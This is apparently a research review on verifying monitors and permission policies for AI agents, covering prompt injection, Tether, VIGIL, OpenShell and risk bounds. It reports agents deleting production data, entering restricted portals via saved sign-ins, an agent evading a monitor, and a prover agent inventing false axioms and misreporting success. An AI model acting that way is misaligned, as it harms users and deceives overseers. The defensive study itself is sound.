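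Injected text can also corrupt an answer without changing the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, and hidden text in one review makes the model praise a bad hotel. The agent makes exactly the tool calls it planned, and no secret leaks. Labels can mark the summary as untrusted, but an honest summary would have the same label. Siu and colleagues' framework could count this as a violation only if someone could tell that the model had followed the hidden text. Some of the injections that Khodayari and Acharya found online attempt this kind of manipulation, aiming to improve someone's reputation.

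A corrupted answer can also lead to a harmful action that the plan allows. If an agent pays any invoice that the quarantined model labels genuine, an attacker can get a fake invoice paid by making the model mislabel it. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the payment is one of the plan's branches. A developer could prevent this by having the plan check the invoice against the company's own purchase records instead of relying on the model's answer.

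## What can be proved about an agent's permissions and tools?

Most limits on what an agent may do work against both attacks and honest mistakes, just as checking an invoice against the company's records works whether the invoice is forged or simply wrong. This matters because most of the real-world harms that Wang and colleagues catalogued involved no injected text. In many of them, the agent acted on the wrong target or used authority that nothing limited. Tools can also change after a user has approved them. For each of these failures, a developer can write a property that forbids it and depends only on what software outside the model can observe.

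| Failure | Property | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent deletes only objects on a list that the user fixed before the run | What each command will delete |
| Authority without a limit | The agent publishes a private file only after its owner has approved that file | Which files are private, and who owns them |
| Tool changed after approval | The agent calls a tool only if its current description is the one the user approved | The description at the time of the call |

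The rule about targets covers cases such as DataTalks.Club, an online community that lost its production systems when Claude Code ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes cloud infrastructure. The command doesn't specify what it will remove, because Terraform reads that from a separate state file, which is an old one in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident. The monitor therefore has to work out what the command would delete and compare it with the user's list of targets. The agent can't write that list, because if it is wrong about the target, it will list the wrong one.

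The rule about publishing covers an incident in which coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories. The agents used employees' accounts, which had permission to publish, and no one had to approve the individual files.

### Approving a tool by its content

An agent learns what a tool does from its description, which the tool's maker can usually edit at any time. If the user's approval is tied to the tool's name, it still applies after the description changes. Tying it to a hash, a fingerprint of the description's text, prevents this. If $d_i(t)$ is the description of tool $t$ at step $i$ and $H$ computes the hash, the rule is

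$$\forall i,t:\;\; \mathrm{calls}(a_i,t)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists j<i:\; \mathrm{approves}_j\bigl(\mathrm{user},\,H(d_i(t))\bigr)$$

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of approval on a tool that changes after the user accepts it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when approval was tied to the name and in 0 of 16 when it was tied to the hash and checked at every call. The hash check works even if the model doesn't notice the change.

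But the hash covers only the description, so if the tool runs on its maker's server, the maker can change the code without changing the description. The rule also doesn't protect against a tool that was already malicious when it was approved. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious add-on's installer in all three runs, and in another three it sent mail through a server that added a hidden recipient every time. Each honest update also needs a new approval.

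### Proving that a new permission stays within a boundary

A monitor can enforce a permission policy perfectly and still fail to prevent harm if the policy allows too much. This risk is particularly relevant when agents help write their own policies. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, a supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request. It can allow a read and block a write through the same service. It also holds the real credentials and adds them to a request only after the request has passed the check. According to NVIDIA, when the policy blocks an agent, the agent can propose a change, which a person approves or rejects.

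A solver can help that person by proving that the new policy allows nothing outside a fixed boundary. Suppose each request $r$ has a method $m$, either read or write, and a database $d$, which is development, staging or production. The security team's boundary allows the agent to read everything but write only to development:

$$B(r)\;=\;(m=\mathrm{read})\;\vee\;(m=\mathrm{write}\wedge d=\mathrm{dev})$$

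The agent proposes this policy:

$$N(r)\;=\;(m=\mathrm{read})\;\vee\;(m=\mathrm{write}\wedge d\neq\mathrm{prod})$$

A busy reviewer might accept it, because it protects production. The solver looks for a request that the new policy allows and the boundary forbids:

$$\exists r:\;\; N(r)\wedge\neg B(r)$$

The boundary allows every read, so such a request must be a write. Its database can be neither production nor development, so the solver returns a write to staging, which shows the reviewer exactly what the change would add. If the agent narrows its proposal to $d=\mathrm{dev}$, the formula requires $d$ both to be development and not to be development. The solver finds that no request satisfies this, which proves that the policy stays within the boundary.

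This example has only six possible requests, so a person could check them all. Real policies contain patterns for web addresses and file paths that match an unlimited number of requests. Testing can't cover every request, but a solver can often answer the question by reasoning about the formulas.

OpenShell's prover uses the solver Z3. In the code change that introduced the prover, zredlined (2026) wrote that it checks, for any policy, whether data can leave and whether the agent can write when the policy's author meant it only to read. The prover found both problems in a test policy.

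The proof assumes that development and production are different databases because they have different names in the formulas. In Lemkin's project they were the same database, so an agent allowed to write only to development could still have deleted the live data.

### Amazon's access-policy analysis

Amazon was using solvers for this purpose long before coding agents became common. In a 2022 keynote, Amazon's Neha Rungta described Zelkova, an engine that helps customers get their access controls right. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* explains that Zelkova grew into services such as IAM Access Analyzer, and that the company's automated-reasoning systems process billions of queries a day. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* describes checks, added in 2023, that let customers test a policy against their own security requirements.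 The method is therefore well established for ordinary cloud permissions, but we can infer little from this about how well people choose boundaries for agents.

A solver can also show that two policies are equivalent by checking that each allows nothing the other forbids. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent shortening the rule might write `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Without brackets, this also allows port 443 outside production, and tests that cover only production would miss the mistake.

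AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now checks every tool request that passes through its agent gateway against policies written in Cedar, Amazon's newer policy language. The proofs about Cedar concern a mathematical model of the language. Amazon tests whether the program customers run matches this model, but the match has not been proved. It uses differential testing, as the title of Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* indicates. This method gives the same inputs to the model and the program and compares the results.

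These checks examine one request at a time, but two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's Greenlight, which went into preview in December 2026, looks for such combinations. Customers write rules in plain language, a language model translates them into formal rules, and a solver searches for any sequence of tool calls that would break them. A gateway then enforces the rules on each call and refuses anything they don't explicitly allow.

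AWS says in its press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, that Greenlight ensures agents always stay within their boundaries. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says the technical documentation is more careful. Greenlight's analysis leaves some questions unanswered, and it assumes that tools truthfully report what they did, so the proof doesn't help if an identity check wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings. The permission check covers only the gateway that the customer names, so it doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one.

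### Tether: following data through shell commands

Coding agents make these combinations harder to track because one shell command can do almost anything. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which an agent may read a confidential inventory and may also upload status reports:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`, which contains nothing confidential.
2. It copies the inventory over `report.txt`.
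3. It runs the same upload command again.

The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that checks only the command must either allow both or block both. Tether labels each file and copies the label to wherever the file's data moves. After the copy, `report.txt` has the inventory's label, so Tether blocks the second upload. This still works if the agent passes the data through ten temporary files first.

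Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable copy of the file system and holding back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes to the real file system and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both. This catches uploads hidden inside a script, which a monitor can't detect from the command's text.

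Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a programming language whose proof checker can verify theorems about the code. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal and that a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. Each has the form

$$\forall \bar a:\;\;\neg\,\mathrm{bad}\bigl(\mathrm{exec}_\Pi(S_0,\bar a)\bigr)$$

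Here $S_0$ is the starting state, $\Pi$ is the policy and $\bar a$ is any finite sequence of actions. One property is that data labelled secret never reaches the agent's context. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights afterwards. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. The prototype makes its decisions by running the same Lean code that the theorems describe, so unlike Cedar it has no second version of that code to test.

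The part of Tether that translates system calls into actions has not been proved correct. If it misses a copy of confidential data, the theorem still holds for the actions it recorded, but the copy keeps a public label and can leave. Sistla and colleagues tested this part by generating chains of file operations with known correct labels, running them in randomly chosen ways and checking the results against those labels. They also had an AI agent try to get around the monitor on ten tasks. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the team had fixed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name.

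On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action, caught 91.6% of the same attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. When Sistla and colleagues gave Tether's policy to Auto Mode, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

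These results probably overstate Tether's effectiveness. Its designers refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so some of the success may come from fitting the rules to those runs. Background processes and database operations are also out of scope. Tether could have prevented the Replit deletion by blocking the connection to the database, but it can't yet distinguish a harmless query from one that empties a table.

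System calls don't always show how a program used its data, so if a script reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them. An agent that searches a whole disk for a word will open secret files along the way, and Tether will treat it as having read them. This caused 17 of the 74 false alarms. Another 50 came from agents editing protected files without being asked to, and many users would want to know about those edits.

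### VIGIL: checking the rules that come with a skill

Some rules require one step to happen before another, rather than forbidding a flow of data. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give agents new abilities. Skills often come with rules in ordinary language, such as "validate this result before using it", but nothing enforces them.

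In their main example, an agent processes video from a moving car to pick out other moving objects. One skill estimates the camera's own motion, and another uses the estimate to find the objects. The rules require the agent to check the estimate first, but it checks only the format of the final output. Every call looks normal and the output passes, although it depends on an unchecked estimate that could hide a pedestrian from the car's planning software. In the notation used earlier for recorded runs, the agent broke this rule:

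$$\Box\;\forall x.\;\bigl(\mathrm{needs\_check}(x)\wedge\mathrm{use}(x)\;\rightarrow\;\blacklozenge\,\mathrm{checked}(x)\bigr)$$

Before each tool call, VIGIL gives a solver the recorded events and the rule. If the events contradict the rule, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which events caused the contradiction. A contradiction here means the agent is about to break a rule, whereas in OpenShell's permission check it means the policy is safe.

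On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. The solver's answers follow from the facts and formulas it receives, so the errors probably arise when VIGIL turns tool calls into facts or ordinary language into formulas. Experiments are the only evidence that those two steps are accurate. VIGIL also assumes that its record of tool calls is complete, and it can't monitor what happens inside a script, although Tether partly can.

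VIGIL can find failures as well as block them. In 216 runs with skills from companies including NVIDIA and Databricks, Li and colleagues confirmed 34 violations. One exposed a defect in how the specifications of NVIDIA's skills fit together, and the maintainer acknowledged it.

### Do these defences prevent the reported harms?

Wang and colleagues tested defences on 62 of their rebuilt incidents, usually defences suggested by the original report or the vendor's fix. For 25 of these incidents, they also wrote adaptive versions, designed to cause the same harm despite the defence. The table shows their combined results for five models.

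| Kind of defence | Harmful runs, ordinary version | Harmful runs, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

Checks on tool calls did well except on cases designed to get past them. The checks that failed matched the form of an action, and the adaptive cases achieved the same effect in another form. The ban on `db:push` has this weakness, and proving that a monitor always enforces it wouldn't remove the weakness. Tracking where data came from held up better because the data's origin stays the same when the action changes form. The ordinary and adaptive columns cover different sets of incidents, though, so the difference between them doesn't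 measure exactly how much adaptation helps.

The tests of confirmation recorded no harm, which is encouraging but easy to overrate. Harm was much more common without defences, so luck probably doesn't explain the result, unless these tests happened to use incidents that current models avoid anyway. However, the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted, and nobody tested confirmation against adaptive versions of the incidents.

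Confirmation also seems to reduce task completion. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). With only 27 runs, the gap could be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues found that confirmation lowered completion more than any other defence, while data-flow tracking let most tasks finish.

### Mistakes within every permission

AWS advises that developers "must assume an agent can do anything within its granted entitlements", which includes making honest mistakes. In one incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, an agent copies a user's files and deletes the originals. The files are iCloud placeholders for data stored online, so the copies don't contain the data. The agent has permission to copy and delete, and the placeholders pass the user's own check. Codex CLI and Claude Code each lost the files in all three runs, the only harm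 either product caused in these tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the mistake.

A developer could forbid it by requiring the agent to download each file in full before deleting the original, but would have to know about placeholders to write that rule. Some harmful actions also leave no sign that a permission check could use. Sistla and colleagues mention an agent that deliberately adds harmful code to a file it may edit. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other need someone or something to interpret the content, which no formal monitor can do by itself.

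Greenlight's solver has the same limit. Dickson, the analyst, points out that mathematics can show a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, told CBINEWS that a finance team can set a maximum refund, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. If the maximum is $50, an agent that refunds $40 to the wrong customer has not broken the rule.

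A limit can still put a proven ceiling on the cost of such mistakes. If a monitor allows at most 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each, and every refund has to pass through it, the company can't lose more than $5,000 a day on refunds, however bad the agent's judgement is. The company can then set the limits so that the maximum loss is one it can afford.

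## Why do systems with proofs still fail, and how can the remaining risk be estimated?

The $5,000 ceiling on refunds holds only if every refund passes through the monitor. If the agent could also pay customers through a second system, the company could lose more than that, and the proof would still be correct. Failures of this kind happened long before AI agents existed, and the best-studied cases show what a proof about an agent might miss.

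### Needham-Schroeder: a dishonest participant

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Everyone has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key for reading those messages. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, they exchange three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number $N_A$, encrypted for Bob.
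2. Bob sends back $N_A$ with his own random number $N_B$, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back $N_B$, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read $N_A$, so Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob. Bob uses $N_B$ in the same way. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham used a logic they had designed for such problems to analyse the protocol, and derived the conclusions that Alice and Bob were meant to reach. Their logic did not cover participants who cheat.

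Gavin Lowe published an attack in 1995, 17 years after the protocol appeared. It requires a dishonest participant, Mallory, who has a legitimate key. Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, who re-encrypts her first message and sends it to Bob. Bob thinks Alice has contacted him and replies with $N_B$, encrypted for her. Mallory can't read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She thinks it is Mallory's answer, decrypts $N_B$ and sends it to him. Mallory can now finish the exchange with Bob while posing as Alice, without breaking any encryption.

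The repair is to add Bob's name to the second message. Alice expects an answer from Mallory, so she would see the wrong name and stop. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe used a program to explore the behaviour of a small model of the protocol. The program found the attack on the original version and no attack on the repaired one. He then proved that if the small repaired system is secure, so is one of any size.

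Even this proof has an assumption that could fail. Analyses of this kind treat encryption as perfect because no protocol could be secure otherwise, as Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) weakened that assumption, proving the repaired protocol secure when it uses standard encryption methods with their own security proofs.

The 1989 analysis was still right about honest participants. An agent guarantee has a similar gap if it assumes that whoever is chatting is the trusted user. Such a guarantee would not cover Ash's deletion of its own email setup for a stranger.

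### WPA2: a secret key that devices used twice

WPA2 is a Wi-Fi security standard in which a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) notes that a 2005 proof showed that this key stays secret. The paper also presents an attack, known as KRACK, that can expose traffic without revealing the key.

The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If the access point gets no reply, it sends that message again, and the device installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter called the nonce, whose values should never repeat under the same key. An attacker can cause the reset by blocking the device's reply.

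Repeating a nonce is dangerous because WPA2's usual encryption combines each message $m$ with a stream of bits that depends only on the key $k$ and the nonce $n$. Writing $c$ for the encrypted message and $\oplus$ for the combining operation, two messages with the same key and nonce give

$$c_1\oplus c_2 = \bigl(m_1\oplus f(k,n)\bigr)\oplus\bigl(m_2\oplus f(k,n)\bigr)=m_1\oplus m_2$$

The key has dropped out, so an attacker who can guess $m_1$ can calculate $m_2$.

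The encryption method had a security proof too, but nobody had proved that the handshake would keep nonces from repeating. The missing property is easy to write:

$$\forall i,j:\;\;(k_i,n_i)=(k_j,n_j)\;\Rightarrow\;m_i=m_j$$

The 2005 proof did not cover the safety property that two encrypted messages with the same key and nonce must be the same message. One trace of the attack refutes this property. The proof remained correct because the attacker never learned the negotiated key. Vanhoef writes that nobody had found a weakness in the handshake in 14 years, so a long record without known attacks was poor evidence that the property held.

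### Bugs at the edge of verified code

Sometimes the property is right but covers only part of the program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate several servers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the code that handles the network and files, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools. A testing toolkit aimed at these places could detect 13 of the 16.

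In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the same tests on verified and unverified software, which gives a clearer picture of what a proof can prevent. They generated random C programs, compiled them with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose core has a machine-checked proof that it preserves a program's meaning.

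Testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified parts, but its verified middle stages had none of the errors found in the middle stages of every other compiler tested. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no case in which CompCert's development version compiled a program wrongly.

The proof removed the errors it covered, so testers could concentrate on the rest. The same approach suits agents. In Tether, hard links created a gap in the unproved translation of system calls, not in the policy engine.

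### When the formal description of an action is wrong

Agents depend more on translation than compilers do, because the monitor has to describe each proposed action in formal terms before checking it. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, the agent fills in a form with fixed fields, and a program converts them into logic. The safety theorem assumes the result is faithful, meaning the real action does what the formula describes and has no side effects the formula omits. If the form described Lemkin's `db:push` as a change to a development database, the monitor could allow the deletion without contradicting the theorem.

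A missing detail can be as harmful as a wrong one. The solver checks whether three things can be true together:

$$s\,\wedge\,[\![j]\!]\,\wedge\,\Phi_{safe}$$

The solver checks whether the current state, the translated action and the safety condition can all hold together. Success shows that the action *can* be safe, not that it must be. If the translation doesn't specify which database a command will reach, the solver may choose the development database and allow the command. The design tries to prevent this by treating every value on the form as fixed, but the form still has to include every value that matters. A check that searches for a violation, as OpenShell's does, is more cautious because it would report that a command with an unspecified database might reach production.

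The guardrail stopped every attack in a simulated money-transfer task with a daily limit of 500, including attempts to split a large payment into small ones. This is good evidence that it keeps a running total correctly, but little evidence of how well it would handle shell commands, because their effects are much harder to describe in a field than the amount of a transfer.

The paper also acknowledges that if the people who write the safety conditions omit one, an agent can take the unsafe action while remaining "mathematically compliant".

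### Proofs that rest on invented axioms

Language models now write many proofs, and proof checkers don't always protect against cheating. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*) saw this when they removed the correctness proofs from Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses, and asked a coding agent to fill the 1,178 gaps.

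After 24 runs, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the checks. A manual audit then found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had made up. The proof checker accepts axioms without proof, and 10 of the 11 were false. One stated, in effect, that any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on a curve. Five other proofs passed in their own modules but broke proofs elsewhere.

The agent's prompt had forbidden new axioms, broken modules, and changes to the specification. A program enforced only the rule against changing the specification. That rule held in all 451 rounds, but the agent broke the other two. Lemkin's code freeze failed for the same reason, since nothing enforced it.

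Sun and colleagues responded with eight automatic checks on the agent's work, including ones that reject new axioms, re-verify every file the agent has edited, and compare the specification with a copy the agent can't change. With the full system, a model wrote a complete proof in 11.4 hours for about $467, using only the 48 axioms people had already put in the trusted library. Without that system, the same model reported that it had finished while seven errors remained.

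In a fresh session, the model that had invented the axioms proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so lack of ability doesn't seem to explain why it invented them. Sun and colleagues blame very long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own earlier work. They also warn that their checks block only the kinds of cheating they know about.

A proof can also be vacuous without any new axiom. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalise the deliberately wrong step "if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$" (the correct value is 45). The model's version required $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the theorem is true only because its condition can never hold. A safety theorem about an agent could have the same defect if its assumptions ruled out every state in which the agent can act. A simple test is to find a realistic run that satisfies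 all the assumptions.

The model of the system may also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to model the software Etcd, Claude instead produced something close to the specification in a published paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The fuzz-test theorems at least covered the parts of a library that their harness used, whereas a theorem about this model would hardly apply to the real program.

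### What does NIST's theorem prove?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, published in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given set of rules.

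The theorem is narrower than the announcement. Vassilev considers a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts and a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. For a blocked prompt $x$ and a number $n$, take the statement

$$T:\;\text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits}$$

There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts. Now suppose that for every $n$, the checker could verify a proof of $T$ for some $x$. We could write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it finds such an $x$, then outputs it. This program has a fixed part of some length $\ell$ and needs about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. For large $n$,

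$$\ell+\log_2 n<n$$

The program would then be shorter than $n$ bits and would output $x$, which contradicts $T$. So for large $n$, some statements of this form are true but the checker can never verify them.

These unprovable truths are about the length of computer programs. They don't concern whether a prompt is harmful or whether the policy catches it, and every $x$ in the proof is a prompt that the policy already blocks. The paper's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. A policy that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. It would be useless, but the theorem applies to it and no prompt evades it.

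The theorem also assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev offers a second version for systems with a maximum prompt length. Its proof has two cases, and in one of them $T$ is false for every blocked prompt, so that case gives no unprovable truth.

This leaves open whether an attacker can get past a particular safeguard and how hard that would be. But there are other good reasons to expect attacks on filters that interpret language to succeed. Vassilev points out that people can disguise a harmful request in countless ways and cites a public competition in which attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. He recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the safeguards and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, all of which makes sense even without the theorem.

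The theorem also doesn't conflict with the proofs about monitors. Some true statements can't be proved, but developers can choose useful properties that can be. For example, the ceiling on refunds can be proved to hold whatever the prompt.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Testing can find mistakes in the assumptions that a proof takes for granted, and it can also limit how often they are likely to matter. Suppose an agent causes harm in a share $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all end without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this chance is only 5%:

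$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 clean runs, the harm rate could still be about 10%, or 11% by Wang and colleagues' method. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one of those runs ends in harm, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider it feasible to establish failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000 by testing, provided that the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use and the method for judging each result is correct.

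Both conditions are hard to meet for agents. Running the rebuilt Replit incident 30,000 times would give a precise harm rate for that one task, but wouldn't show how the agent behaves with an unfamiliar database. The tester would have to sample tasks from the agent's actual work, which may change from month to month. The tester would also have to check the database directly instead of relying on the agent's report. If the operator switches to another model, the earlier runs no longer establish the bound.

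### Combining a tested agent with a verified monitor

A monitor can reduce the number of tests needed, but only if we correctly combine the evidence about the agent with the evidence about the monitor. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 18% of runs, and the monitor, a second language model that reviews the agent's actions, would make a mistake in 5% of runs. If these failures are independent, we can multiply the two rates and expect harm in 0.9% of runs. But the same cases may be difficult for both models. If all the monitor's mistakes happened in runs where the agent attempted harm, harm would occur in 5% of runs.

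Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is justified. Their work began with the safety assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where either of two separate systems could shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

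Call the complex component $A$ and the simple one $B$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $A$ fails on a given occasion, and $p_B$ the probability that $B$ is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one occasion on which it would fail. If $B$ is perfect, the combined system can't fail. If $B$ is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever $A$ does. Therefore

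$$P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;P(A\text{ fails and }B\text{ is imperfect})\;=\;p_A\times p_B$$

The last step is valid because $B$'s imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. Once we know the two probabilities, learning that $B$ has a flaw somewhere doesn't change how likely $A$ is to fail this time. That wouldn't be true of a reviewer's mistake on a particular case, which may be a sign that the case is hard.

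For an agent, $A$ can be the language model and $B$ a monitor that checks every action. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, the least harmful of the five models caused harm in 18% of the runs with the hazard. Suppose we have a 5% doubt, chosen only for illustration, that the monitor is perfect at stopping those harms. Then

$$0.18\times0.05=0.009$$

so the probability of harm in such a run is at most 0.9%. With the most harmful model, at 33%, it would be at most about 1.7%. Most ordinary runs contain no such hazard, so these aren't estimates of harm in everyday use.

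The 0.9% is also an average of two very different cases. Over a thousand runs, there is a 95% chance that the monitor is perfect and no run ends in harm, and a 5% chance that it is imperfect and about 180 runs could end in harm. The average of about nine harmful runs shouldn't reassure an operator who couldn't survive 180 deletions.

The bound also depends on what counts as perfect. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish a perfect component from one with a valid proof, because the specification may be wrong. The 5% therefore has to cover every reason the monitor might fail to prevent the harm, including an omitted property, a bad translation, an invented axiom and an action that bypasses the monitor. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a proof is correct might still reasonably put the chance that the monitor is imperfect at 5%.

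Some mistakes could affect the agent and the monitor together. If a configuration file labels the production database as a test database, the agent may delete it for that reason, and the monitor may allow the deletion for the same reason. Corrupted provenance could mislead both in the same way. Littlewood and Rushby add a term $C$ for the probability of such a shared fault:

$$P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;C+(1-C)\times p_A\times p_B$$

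If $C$ is 1%, the bound rises from 0.9% to about 1.9%, and more than half of it comes from the shared fault. An independent check of the label would then help more than a better model or a more careful proof of the monitor.

The estimates of $p_A$ and $p_B$ may also rest on the same evidence. If the agent fails in testing because nobody understood the requirements, that failure should also increase doubt about the monitor. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, treat this dependence between beliefs as a problem that multiplying the two estimates doesn't solve.

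Finally, the bound covers only failures to stop a harmful action. A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when it shouldn't. In 1997, the main instrument displays on American Airlines Flight 903 went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had detected a roll rate above 40 degrees per second, treated the data as implausible and triggered a reset. The data was correct, and the monitor worked as its designers had specified. An agent's monitor could do similar damage by blocking the command that restores a deleted database, so its assessors need a separate estimate for wrongful blocks.

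### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The 18% and the 3/n bound apply to runs drawn from a fixed set of situations. An attacker can look for a rare situation in which the system fails and create it on purpose. If an input would turn up by chance once in a billion runs, 30,000 random tests have only a 0.003% chance of including it. So the tests could correctly show a very low failure rate for ordinary users and still miss an input that an attacker can use every day.

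Even an attacker with no special insight can succeed by trying many times. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 runs without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the rate is just below that limit and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attackers also learn from their failures. For the checks on tool calls that Wang and colleagues tested, the 4% harm rate in ordinary runs would have greatly underestimated the 28% rate in adaptive runs.

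An attacker also changes the Littlewood-Rushby calculation. A prompt that reliably makes the model attempt a harmful action raises $p_A$ from 18% to nearly 100%. The bound is then close to $p_B$, the 5% doubt about the monitor, so the risk is up to 5%. If the attacker finds a flaw in the monitor, the attack may work every time until someone fixes that flaw.

A proof that covers every input is therefore especially valuable against attackers, provided its assumptions hold. Random testing is a poor way to check those assumptions, because Mallory's attack and the repeated Wi-Fi key both required someone to interfere with messages in a particular order. Skilled testers trying to break the system are more likely to find such a sequence. If they fail, the operator learns how much effort the system has withstood, but can't convert that into a failure rate.

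## Which failures should be formalised first?

Even a short property takes careful work to specify. The approval rule for Lemkin's database required decisions about who owns a table, how long an approval lasts and what counts as destroying data. A developer who got any of these wrong could end up with a valid proof of the wrong rule. A team can't do this work for every possible failure at once, so it must choose which to formalise first. It could start with harms that have already happened, what a capable attacker could do, an analysis of what people stand to lose, or flaws that a single mechanism can remove.

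### Harms that have already happened

A reported harm is evidence that a danger is real, and the danger may be one that nobody would have thought of. For example, an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, and the government began investigating in September 2026. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident and tested five current models on it. The models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of 30 control runs. A developer listing dangers from scratch could easily overlook a saved sign-in.

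In the early 2000s, faulty device drivers, many from outside companies, were a leading cause of Windows crashes, so Microsoft Research built SLAM, a program that checks whether a driver obeys the rules for using the Windows kernel, such as never acquiring a lock it already holds. SLAM replaces the driver with a simpler program that has only true-or-false variables, then searches every path through it. If it finds a violation, it checks whether the real driver could follow the same path. If not, SLAM adds detail to the simpler program and searches again. Microsoft later gave driver developers a tool based on SLAM.

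Crashes led Microsoft to focus on drivers, but the rules it wrote describe how any driver should use the kernel, so they also apply to drivers that have never crashed. Similarly, an agent developer could respond to the Replit deletion by studying database credentials in general.

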